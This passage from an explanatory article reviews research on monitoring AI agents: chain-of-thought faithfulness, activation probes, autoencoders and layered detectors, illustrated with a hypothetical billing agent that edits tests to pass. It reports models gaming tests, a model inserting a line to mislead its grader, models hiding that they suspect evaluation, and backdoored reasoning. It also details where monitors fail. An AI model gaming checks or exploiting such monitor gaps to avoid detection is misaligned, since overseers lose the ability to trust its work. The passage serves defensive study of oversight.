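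Their alternative is to compare how much the text helps the agent with how much it helps another model. Suppose a chain of thought raises the agent's success rate on a set of tasks from 40% to 80%, but raises an equally capable second model's only from 40% to 60%. The second model gets only half of the agent's 40-percentage-point gain, which would suggest that the text contains something that model can't decode.

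It is hard to find a suitable second model. A copy of the agent could probably read the hidden code too, and a weaker model might gain less even from reasoning that contains no hidden code. Anwar and colleagues have shown in controlled experiments that the gap varies with the strength of the encoding, but this does not yet show that the test can detect a code that a model developed by itself.

### Checking the tests themselves

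Lanham and colleagues acknowledged that they had no independent way to know the model's real reasoning, so they couldn't confirm that their tests gave the right verdicts. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) addressed this by constructing cases in which they knew which explanations were faithful. In one case, they gave one copy of a model the false fact that Rihanna is a researcher, and another copy the false fact that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer "no" when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation that she is a researcher is faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second.

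A working test should give the matching explanation a higher score than the mismatched one, which random guessing would do half the time. Zaman and Srivastava tried seven tests, including cutting the reasoning, planting mistakes in it, paraphrasing it and using filler. All seven often did no better than chance. Tests that produced a graded score did better than those that gave only a yes or no.

The main experiments used two small models, with seven and nine billion parameters. The researchers mostly planted the false facts through the prompt and wrote the explanations themselves, so the result applies more to short explanations than to an agent's long reasoning. But Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva have since compared such tests with known ground truth in their 2026 paper, *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*. To interpret a faithfulness score, such as one in a developer's system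 card, a reader needs to know at least which test produced it.

### When the model needs its reasoning

Most cue tests use clues that a model can follow without writing out its reasoning. METR tested what happens when clues are harder to use. It wrote 131 clues, ranging from ones that stated the answer to ones that required a calculation, such as adding 4,002 to the length of a Latin phrase. It paired them with maths problems that the models had failed to solve in ten attempts, and asked for a number rather than using multiple choice, so that a lucky guess was very unlikely.

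METR also used two definitions of faithfulness. The strict one requires the model to acknowledge the clue, while the relaxed one also accepts reasoning that shows every major step of working the clue out. In METR's example, a model receives the clue "7 + 8 * 2", writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This is unfaithful in the strict sense because the dream is invented, but it meets the relaxed definition because the reasoning shows the calculation. METR examined 21,272 runs in which the models could not have used the clue without reasoning, and found only three that were plausibly unfaithful in the relaxed sense.

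This supports Korbak and colleagues' argument that hard tasks force models to write out their reasoning. In October 2026, Bürger and colleagues found that this argument has a limit, because a model may need written reasoning for the task but not for the part the monitor is looking for.

In one of their tasks, the model had to choose between ten thyroid conditions from a patient's records. They kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning, which rules out a justification written after the model had settled on its answer. Then they removed one detail, such as the patient's sex, and compared how often the model was right with and without it. If it was right 50% of the time with the detail and 40% without it, at least (50 − 40) / 50, or 20%, of the correct answers must have depended on that detail.

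For the patient's sex, the real figure was also about a fifth, yet the chains of thought almost never used it as a reason. Further tests suggested that the patient's sex mostly affected the diagnosis by biasing the reasoning that led to it. When the researchers added the patient's sex only after the reasoning had reached a diagnosis, it had little effect.

Bürger and colleagues therefore distinguish four levels of need, which the table illustrates with a patient's age.

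| What the model needs its reasoning for | How age could affect the diagnosis | Test results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly nothing | The model could make the diagnosis without writing anything | Models often leave out influences |
| Reaching the answer | The model has to convert laboratory values in writing, but can take age into account separately | Some influences still go unmentioned |
| Processing the influence | Age subtly tilts the written reasoning | Some influences still go unmentioned |
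| Many consecutive steps about the influence | The model has to work through what the patient's age implies | Models have rarely hidden it |

METR's harder clues probably belong in the last row. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work there if nobody has trained the model to make its reasoning look good, the text is still legible, and the model has little control over its chain of thought. Their tests covered harmless influences and models with at most 31 billion parameters. Their scoring also has a loophole, because a model could get a perfect score by claiming to have used every detail in the patient's records.

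For the billing agent, a slight preference for quick fixes could work like the patient's sex, tilting the reasoning without ever appearing in it.

### Does detection depend on faithfulness?

Some researchers worry that people trust written reasoning too readily. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers on models with chains of thought treated the written reasoning as a way to interpret the model.

 

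OpenAI argues that a monitor doesn't need faithful reasoning. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), Guan, Wang and colleagues call faithfulness too strict a requirement and hard or even impossible to measure. They give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its written reasoning is incomplete, but a monitor can still follow it if it can supply the missing fact. OpenAI therefore tracks monitorability and cares about faithfulness only as far as it affects monitorability.

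METR's clue experiment supports this view. METR gave OpenAI's o3 model the maths problems and the chains of thought, but not the clues, and asked it to judge whether the solver had used a clue. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged about 4% of those that didn't. It caught 99% even when the clues were so easy that the models didn't need to reason about them, although the reasoning was often unfaithful in those cases. The test was artificial, because METR had told the models to use the clues, and the runs without clues involved easier problems. METR also warns that simple behaviour, such as letting a protected characteristic affect a CV review, may leave no trace in the written reasoning.

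Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that evidence for one of these properties doesn't establish the other. In one of their studies, models looked for security flaws in code. Suppressing a pattern in one model's activations that was linked to identifying a flaw changed 15 of 59 verdicts, while suppressing random patterns changed 5 to 11. This is modest evidence that the stated reasoning was related to the computation. The monitoring was the weaker part. Three other models judged the analyses with the correct answers available, but recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

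In another study, a model changed its answers when told what an expert supposedly thought. A monitor classified all 22 test cases correctly, but so did a rule based only on the final answer. The monitor's perfect score therefore can't be used to judge whether the reasoning was faithful.

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures faithfulness and monitorability separately. In the faithfulness test, a second model reads the first model's reasoning on one question and predicts how the first model will answer a slightly different one. The score depends on how much the reasoning improves the prediction. In the monitorability test, the researchers change the model's answer by altering the prompt, and a monitor has to detect the prompt's influence from the reasoning alone. They score the monitor with OpenAI's g-mean² measure.

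The billing agent shows how the two positions differ. Suppose the agent writes that fixing the shared library would be slow and that it will change the expected total instead because nobody checks that file. It doesn't explain how it found the bug or what else it considered. This reasoning would fail a strict faithfulness test, but it would be enough for a monitor to raise an alarm, as OpenAI's position implies. Li and colleagues could accept the alarm and still object to using the same text to explain why the agent prefers shortcuts.

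Now suppose the agent writes only that the test expects 107.50, that the program returns 107.49, and that changing the expected total will make the test pass. Every statement is true, and the edit may depend on them, so cutting or altering the text could change what the agent does. But the agent has left out that it knows 107.50 is correct, so a monitor reading the text can't distinguish cheating from an honest mistake.

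A check for completeness might not help either. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, score whether a chain of thought contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output. The billing agent's reasoning might pass, because anyone could make its edit from those three statements. Emmons and colleagues say their method should accompany, not replace, tests against deliberately evasive models.

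The second example supports Li and colleagues, since a good result on a faithfulness test would give false reassurance. It doesn't refute OpenAI, whose evaluations would count the missed cheating as a failure of monitorability. For a developer who wants to catch misbehaviour, the monitor's success rate is more useful than a faithfulness result. Faithfulness tests can then help explain the monitor's failures. If the decisive fact is missing from the text, a stronger monitor won't find it there, and the developer needs evidence from the agent's actions or activations. A stronger monitor may be enough if the fact is in the text but was overlooked.

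## Reading activations with probes

A fact that is missing from an agent's written reasoning may still be present in its activations, where developers can look for it with a probe. Running a probe on every token adds almost no computation. The harder parts are choosing good training examples and combining thousands of token scores into one verdict.

### Building a probe

The developer starts with labelled examples. For the billing agent, these could be 1,000 recorded sessions, some where it tampered with a test and others where it fixed the bug honestly. The developer runs each session through the agent's model and saves the activations from one layer, often near the middle.

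At that layer, each token has a list of numbers, *h*, which in a large model is thousands of entries long. A linear probe has a weight for each entry, which together form the list *w*, and one extra number, *b*. Its score for the token is

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The product w · h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The function σ then converts the total, including *b*, to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a model has only two activations per token, 1.5 and 0.5, and the probe has weights 2 and −1, with *b* = −1. The total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the score is 0.82.

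Training leaves the agent's own weights unchanged and adjusts only *w* and *b* to reduce a penalty of −log p for a bad example and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one. A tampering example with a score of 0.82 adds a penalty of 0.20, while one with a score of 0.10 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes add the most.

A linear probe works only if the model represents the property along roughly one direction in its activations. Some designs relax this requirement by first passing the activations through a small neural network.

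The probe also has to combine its token scores, which it can do by taking their average or maximum. An attention probe learns a second set of weights that determines how much each token counts towards the average. The developer then uses harmless sessions to set a cut-off, as with a text monitor.

### A probe for high-stakes conversations

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used this method to find conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as medical or investment advice. The researchers had GPT-4o write about 8,000 training examples, then removed those that a simple word-counting program could classify from giveaway words such as "emergency" and "trivial". After comparing layers, they trained the probes on layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B.

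On six outside datasets, the best probes ranked a high-stakes conversation above a low-stakes one more than 91% of the time on average. Language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters did about as well by reading the text, but needed roughly a million times as much computation. The difference is this large because Llama had already computed the activations while answering the user. A developer who wanted to probe text from another model would also have to run Llama on it.

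The probes were weaker at a strict cut-off. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, while the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using probes as a first filter, where a false alarm only leads to a closer look.

A few examples from the setting where the probe will run can help a lot. McKenzie and colleagues raised the ranking figure from 91% to 94% with 32 such examples and to more than 97% with 256, which put the probe ahead of every language model they had tested. The comparison favours the probe, because the language models they had trained as classifiers didn't get the same extra examples.

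Handwritten tests exposed odd mistakes. The probe rated a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency". Jokes and respectable language, as in "responsible money laundering", sometimes lowered the score of a serious request. A request for instructions on harassing people scored lower when it followed a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona.

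GPT-4o also labelled the test data, so the probe may partly have learned GPT-4o's criteria for what is high-stakes. The researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with GPT-4o's labels 86.7% of the time, more often than the human annotators agreed with one another.

### Ten suspicious tokens in 100,000

The Barcelona request is a mild case of a problem that gets much worse as inputs get longer. Suppose a harmful request contains ten suspicious tokens that each score 1, and every other token scores 0. If the whole input is 100 tokens long, the average is 0.1. If the same request sits inside 100,000 tokens of ordinary code, the average is 0.0001. Real scores for harmless tokens vary, and even slight variation across the other 99,990 tokens would hide such a small difference.

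The maximum doesn't shrink as the input grows, but every additional token is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose 1 harmless token in 100,000 scores above the cut-off and these errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless text of 100,000 tokens is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 63%.

For a text of 1,000 tokens, the chance of a false alarm is only about 1%. To keep it at 1% on the longer text, the developer would need a cut-off that only 1 harmless token in 10 million exceeds, and a cut-off that strict would also miss more attacks. In practice, neighbouring tokens share much of their context, so false alarms tend to cluster. This makes the real chance lower than 63% for the same error rate per token, but it still rises with the length of the text.

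A compromise is to average the scores within a short sliding window and take the highest average. With a window of ten tokens, one stray token scoring 1 among nine scoring 0 gives an average of 0.1, while ten tokens in a row scoring 1 give an average of 1. This works if the evidence is concentrated in one place. In the tests by McKenzie and colleagues, where the stakes often depended on the whole conversation, sliding windows generally did worse than averaging the scores of all tokens.

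### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, January 2026) describes how Google DeepMind dealt with this problem in a commercial system. The probes are designed to detect prompts in which users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. This is difficult because people who defend computers ask similar questions. One of the harmless examples is a question about how attackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 breach of Equifax, a credit agency.

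The team trained most of its probes on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on very long inputs made by adding whole code repositories to a request. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The harmful ones contained a request for a cyberattack at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. Training directly on long inputs also worked, but cost 22 times as much because the activations did not fit in the processors' memory.

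Kramár and colleagues tried several new designs. MultiMax adds together the highest token score from each of several scorers. The rolling attention probe computes a weighted average within each ten-token window and takes the highest average. The team found other designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that perform best. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs, and the two that the team selected both resembled MultiMax.

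The table compares some of the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a text monitor. The disguised attacks are harmful requests that another model rewrote as stories.

| Monitor | Long harmless inputs flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
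| Attention probe, switched to maximum after training | 44.0% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Rolling attention probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| AlphaEvolve's final probe | 1.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

As expected from the arithmetic, the averaging probe missed nearly every long attack, and using the maximum instead caught them all but flagged 44% of the harmless inputs. The rolling attention probe largely solved the length problem without any long training examples, and the team chose it for further experiments.

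Kramár and colleagues combined the error rates into one weighted figure, which was 2.6% for the rolling attention probe, 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.2% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The margins of error are wide enough that the order could easily change. The researchers write in one passage that a variant of this probe outperformed all the language models, but its error in their own results was 2.5%.

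The rolling attention probe scores so close to Flash because the weighting counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. That makes sense for a service where nearly every request is harmless, but the probe missed about twice as many multi-turn and disguised attacks as Flash did. A developer more worried about rare, serious misuse would need different weights, and might then choose a different monitor.

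Google has since put misuse probes into the public versions of Gemini, and says this research by Kramár and colleagues informed them. That makes it the best evidence that probes are practical at full scale. But the research covers only users' requests, not the model's outputs or whether a probe could stop a response partway through. Kramár and colleagues also warn that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence. Like McKenzie and colleagues, they got better results for the money by sending uncertain cases to a language model.

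### Predicting the answer before the reasoning ends

In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave harmful requests to five open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and used probes on the reasoning to try to predict whether each model would refuse or comply. The written reasoning did not predict this well. One model wrote that a request was illegal and that it shouldn't answer, then answered anyway.

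To get labels, the researchers cut each chain of thought after every sentence, had the model answer from that point, and recorded whether the answer was safe. They trained a linear probe on the activations at the end of each sentence. They scored it with F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of the monitor's positive verdicts that are correct) and has a maximum of 100. Since most answers were unsafe, they measured how well each monitor identified the safe ones.

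With the smallest of the main models and one set of harmful requests, the probe reached an F1 of 69. GPT-4.1-nano, which read the reasoning, reached 52, and a classifier built to recognise harmful text scored about the same. The probe also beat GPT-4.1 and a group of seven computer science students. The students who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they picked up on irrelevant clues such as the length of the reasoning.

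The probe did better than the text monitors in most comparisons, but for two of the five models, one of the text classifiers slightly or clearly beat it on a measure that covers all possible cut-offs.

The probe could also predict the answer early. Its F1 rose steadily from about 50, before the model had written any reasoning, to between 75 and 80 at the end. Chan and colleagues considered it reliable from about halfway through the reasoning. In longer chains of thought, it could use the first 20 sentences to predict an answer that came up to 50 sentences later. A developer could use these early predictions to stop a harmful answer before the model begins writing it.

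The figure of 50 at the start suggests that part of the signal comes from the request rather than from the model's reasoning. The model is probably more likely to refuse some requests than others. Similarly, a probe on the billing agent might give a high score to any failing test that is tedious to fix, before the agent has chosen a fix. The researchers also caution that the activations may correlate with the answers without helping to cause them.

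### Models that reason without words

Some experimental models don't write out their reasoning. A continuous thought model, for example, feeds its activations back in as the next input instead of picking a word, so a text monitor can read only the answer.

*Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, April 2026) tested whether a probe could take over. Ramjee trained a small model on 10,000 stories about social situations and planted two secret triggers. The first trigger alone made the model reason towards an immoral action but still choose a moral one 92% of the time. This was almost the same rate as with no trigger, so an observer who saw only the choices could hardly have told the two cases apart. The second trigger had no effect alone, but when both were present the model chose the immoral action 88% of the time.

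Ramjee trained probes on cases that included the second trigger, where the model's choices differed, and tested them on cases without it, where the choices looked alike. Accuracy was 89.4% at the first of six wordless reasoning steps but fell to 58.3% by the sixth, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A monitor that read only the last step would therefore have missed most of the signal. Ramjee interprets the decline as a bad plan that forms early and fades as the model settles on a harmless answer.

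Another possible explanation is that the probe detected traces of the first trigger, which appeared in every immoral case and no moral case in both training and testing. Those traces would also be strongest at the start. Distinguishing the two explanations would require cases in which the model reasons badly without a trigger.

The experiment also used GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019. Ramjee did not test other designs that reason without text, such as those with recurrent depth. The experiment shows that a probe can work when there is no text, but it provides little evidence of how well one would work on a large model that had developed bad plans by itself.

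### How far the results carry over to frontier models

Activation monitoring is becoming more necessary for the most capable models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, says Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey sees this as a reason to improve and deploy monitors that read activations. The team now prioritises detecting misbehaviour that models don't put into words.

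The evidence for such monitors is much stronger for requests than for a model's own choices. Google's work shows that probes can recognise a dangerous subject in requests to a large commercial model. Most results on a model's own choices come from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and many concern simple decisions such as whether to refuse. An agent that sabotages a project over several hours might leave a weaker or more scattered signal.

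Model size alone might not be an obstacle. The probe that Chan and colleagues trained on a 32-billion-parameter model did better than the one for the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. The shortage of realistic examples may be harder to overcome. A developer can collect thousands of harmful requests but may have only a handful of real cases in which its newest model tried to deceive someone. It would have to stage the rest, and a probe trained on staged cases could learn to recognise the staging instead of the deception.

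Developers also have to repeat much of the work for each model. The weights in *w* correspond to particular positions in one model's activations, and a new model may arrange the same information differently. Customers who can only use a model through the developer's servers usually can't build a probe, because they don't have access to the activations.

### What a probe leaves out

A probe detects only what someone chose to label. If the billing agent stops editing tests and starts changing the system clock so that they pass, a probe for test tampering may miss this. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and note that deciding in advance what to monitor and collecting data for each concept take a lot of work. Running dozens of probes at once would take little compute, but would still leave some behaviours uncovered. Labels can also be too narrow, as Jiang and colleagues found when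 they labelled only successful cheats.

The score also comes without a reason. A value of 0.93 for test tampering could mean that the agent plans to change the expected total, or that the word "test" appears often. The developer can see which tokens scored highest, which helps with mistakes like the one about emergency exits but doesn't explain why the agent is doing something.

The most serious weakness of probes for catching misbehaviour is that they may detect a topic instead of the intention the developer is looking for. In Google's tests, the rolling attention probe flagged 6.7% of short, harmless questions about cybersecurity, but only 0.7% of short, ordinary prompts. The same error would cause many false alarms at a company whose agents edit tests all day for good reasons.

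The usual remedy is to include harmless training examples that look as similar as possible to the bad ones. For the billing agent, these would include sessions in which the specification shows that the test is wrong and the agent rightly changes it. If both kinds of session contain the same edit, a probe can't use the edit to tell them apart. It may still rely on something other than the agent's intention, such as whether the specification appears in the transcript.

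### Turning activations into text

Several methods from 2026 produce a description of the activations instead of a score. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced the best known of these, the natural language autoencoder. It uses two copies of the model under study. One copy receives the activations for a single token and writes a short description. The other reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activations. Training needs no labelled data. It rewards the pair when the reproduction is close, so the description has to contain much of the information in the activations.

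Anthropic used the method to examine new Claude models before release. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a script, but it used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True". According to the descriptions of its activations, the line was meant to mislead whoever graded the work, although nothing in the model's output mentioned a grader. A probe for a topic would miss this kind of intention.

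The researchers also looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised when it was being tested. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description suggested a test. They flagged 4% of transcripts from ordinary coding work, but more than 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. This adds to the worry about staged examples, since a probe trained on them could detect the model's suspicion.

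The descriptions often contain false statements. One description, generated from a text about Korean historical records, included a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions for several nearby tokens. They advise checking anything important with another method. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a more basic objection, that the method identifies what an activation contains without explaining it.

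Compute is the main obstacle to live use. A description of the activations for a single token can run to nearly 500 tokens, so describing every token in a 10,000-token chain of thought could produce close to 5 million tokens of text. Describing only a sample of tokens takes less compute but can miss things. In a test where Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote openly that it suspected an evaluation, the 50 sampled tokens often fell outside that passage, and the method found less suspicion than reading the text did.

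In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried averaging the activations over a window and describing the average. With 256-token windows, the same chain of thought would need about 40 descriptions. As with probes, the result depends on how widely the evidence is spread. When a small model invented the result of a failed lookup, signs of the invention appeared throughout the invented passage, and wider windows helped until they extended beyond it. When a model was keeping a secret word, the signal was mostly at the start of its reply, so averaging weakened it.

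They also reduced the number of false claims by adding a short final round of training in which a language model rewarded true statements and penalised false ones. Using this reward from the start had made the descriptions vague. But none of their changes helped much in determining whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. If so, a better translator wouldn't help a developer find out whether the billing agent would have fixed the bug properly with more time.

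An activation oracle is a related tool that answers questions about a set of activations, such as whether the model thinks someone is testing it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that an ordinary text monitor can read the output of either tool. An oracle is more direct, but the question can suggest the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles and found that simple changes in wording shifted the oracles' scores by up to ten percentage points, and that the oracles sometimes made up confident answers.

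For now, these methods are most useful after an alarm. A probe can monitor every token, and when its score jumps, the developer can generate descriptions of just the few dozen tokens around the jump. A reviewer could then read these descriptions and check them against the transcript.

### Reading single neurons

A neuron is a unit inside a layer that responds to some pattern and adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations, scaled by how strongly it responds. Researchers long thought single neurons were hopeless to interpret, because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation was that a network with too few neurons uses the same neuron for several unrelated concepts.

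Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, argues that this explanation was mostly wrong. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative responses separately. About 7% more have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. An apparent mixture is often one concept that has branched out. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

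Anthropic published supporting evidence on 23 November. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the activations. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model adds the same name, "John", in two unrelated contexts, when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the writer of the fourth Gospel.

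Others doubt how much this changes. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Another sceptic, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Both sides could be right, since researchers could know what most of the parts do and still understand little of what they do together.

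The number of neurons involved is also a problem for live monitoring. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, found that only a small share of neurons matter for any one token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and found that this share falls in larger models, but the number that matter rises. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. It is unclear how much of this applies to the leading companies' models, whose designs are secret, although testingthewaters (2026) expects at least some of it to transfer, in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*.

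Neurons could still help with two weaknesses of probes. One is that probes need labelled examples. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), the researchers chose neurons by what they respond to and what they add, then used them directly as detectors. These detectors generally found harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. A developer could therefore set up a rough detector for a new kind of misbehaviour on the day someone thinks of it, then replace the detector with a probe after collecting enough cases.

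The other is that a probe's score comes without reasons. Many probes read the running total to which each neuron adds its list of numbers. Because a linear probe only multiplies and adds, a developer can work out how much each neuron contributed to the probe's total before σ is applied. If a neuron's list has a product of 0.4 with the probe's weights and the neuron responds with a strength of 3, it adds 1.2 to the probe's total. Other parts of the network also contribute, so the neurons would explain only part of the score.

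For the billing agent, such a breakdown might show that most of a high score came from neurons that respond to unit tests and hardcoded values. A reviewer would learn more from that than from the number 0.93. But the same neurons would probably also respond when the agent corrected a faulty test, so the reviewer would still have to read the specification.

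## Running the detectors together on live traffic

A reviewer can study a few alarms a day in that much detail, but a large developer's agents may run millions of sessions. No single detector is enough, because those that use little compute make too many mistakes and the accurate ones use too much to run on everything. Developers therefore combine detectors, and have to decide which traffic to cover, which detector reads it first, what waits for a verdict, who gets the alert, and what that person can stop.

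### Which traffic to cover

A developer's models serve customers and its own staff. They also run in training and evaluations, often with fewer restrictions. A monitor can only catch bad sessions where it is running, so the whole system's recall is the detector's recall multiplied by the share of bad sessions it covers. A detector with 90% recall that covers half of the bad sessions catches 45% of all bad sessions.

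The share of all traffic that is monitored is a poor substitute for that number. Suppose a developer monitors 99% of its sessions, and the remaining 1% are experiments in which agents practise breaking into computers. If most of the misbehaviour happens in those experiments, the developer's monitoring will miss most of it.

Monitoring all traffic with a language model is expensive. Kramár and colleagues estimate that using a monitor about as capable as the monitored model could double the cost of running the service. Probes are far cheaper but detect only behaviours for which there are labelled examples, so a developer on a budget may use probes to check all its traffic for a few known dangers and a language model to check only part of it for everything else.

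### Which detector reads first

Usually, a detector that needs little compute runs first and passes whatever it flags to a language model. This helps most when bad sessions are rare, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 sessions are bad. A language-model monitor with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 90 of the bad sessions. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless sessions, or about 10,000. Fewer than 1 in 100 alarms is real. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each alarm would need almost 1,700 hours.

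A probe with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate can screen sessions before the monitor reads them. The probe forwards 95 bad sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones, so the monitor reads roughly 10,100 sessions instead of a million. The monitor then flags about 85 of the bad sessions and 100 of the harmless ones. Nearly half of the alarms are now real, and reviewing all the alarms takes about 31 hours. But the system misses four or five bad sessions that the monitor would have caught by itself.

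A looser cut-off on the probe can recover most of these. A false alarm from the probe only means that the monitor reads a harmless session, but the monitor never reads a bad session that the probe misses. If the probe flagged 5% of harmless sessions and caught 99 of the bad ones, the monitor would read about 50,000 sessions and flag 89 bad ones and 500 harmless ones.

Kramár and colleagues tested a version with two cut-offs on requests to Gemini. Requests that the probe scored below the lower cut-off went through, those above the upper one counted as attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged only the ones in between. The combination made slightly fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlap. Beyond a certain point, sending more requests to Flash made the results worse, presumably because the probe was more reliable than Flash on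 requests it scored very high or very low.

Anthropic uses a similar arrangement against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the system refuses 0.05% of production traffic and needs a fortieth of the computation of a classifier that reads every exchange. Anthropic puts the extra computation at about 1%.

According to a summary by United Nations University, the probe escalates about 5.5% of exchanges, and the final score gives the probe a weight of 55% and the text classifier 45%. A low classifier score therefore doesn't necessarily clear an exchange that the probe scored highly. If the probe scored an exchange at 0.9 and the classifier at 0.3, the final score would be 0.63, which might still be high enough to block it. This could help catch harmful requests that are worded innocently.

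### When detectors make the same mistakes

False alarms fall from 10,000 to 100 only if the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. In practice, both are often likely to wrongly flag the same sessions, such as one in which the billing agent rightly corrects a faulty test.

If each detector has a false positive rate of p, and the correlation between their false alarms is ρ, the share of harmless sessions that both flag is

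p² + ρp(1 − p).

With p = 0.01 and no correlation, this is 0.0001, which gives the 100 false alarms. With a correlation of 0.2, it is 0.00208, which gives about 2,100. Including the 85 real alarms, even this weak correlation would leave reviewers with almost 2,200 alarms to check instead of about 185, or about 12 times as many.

Shared misses, by contrast, do extra harm only when either detector can raise the alarm alone. A bad session then escapes only if both detectors miss it, so the second detector helps only by catching sessions the first one misses. When both detectors have to flag a session, a miss by either one is enough to lose it, so it does no extra harm if they miss the same sessions. The table continues the invented example.

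| Arrangement | Sessions the language model reads | Bad sessions caught, out of 100 | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 1,000,000 | 90 | 10,000 |
| Probe first, unrelated errors | 10,100 | 85 | 100 |
| Probe first, false alarms correlated at 0.2 | 10,100 | 85 | 2,100 |
| Probe first, identical false alarms | 10,100 | 85 | 10,000 |
| Either can raise the alarm, unrelated errors | 1,000,000 | 99 or 100 | 19,900 |
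| Either can raise the alarm, monitor misses all that the probe misses | 1,000,000 | 95 | 19,900 |

Detectors that read different evidence, such as activations and text, should share fewer errors than two language models reading the same transcript. The overlap also depends on how the detectors are trained. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model's refusals of dangerous biology requests separately from the classifiers that detect those requests, "to decorrelate our safeguards". Training a probe on labels from the language model that will check its alarms increases the overlap, because the probe also learns that model's mistakes.

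A developer can measure shared false alarms from its own records by taking the harmless sessions that the probe escalates and counting how many the monitor also flags. Measuring misses is much harder. In the example, the probe lets through about 990,000 sessions, of which 5 are bad. A team that read 10,000 of these sessions at random would have only about a 5% chance of finding a bad one. The developer therefore has to estimate recall from staged sessions instead.

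### What waits for a verdict

Holding every action until the monitor has read it can cause a long delay. If an agent makes 200 tool calls and each check takes three seconds, the session takes ten minutes longer. Holding only the ten calls that reach outside the agent's workspace would cut the delay to 30 seconds, but one of the other 190 might be harmful.

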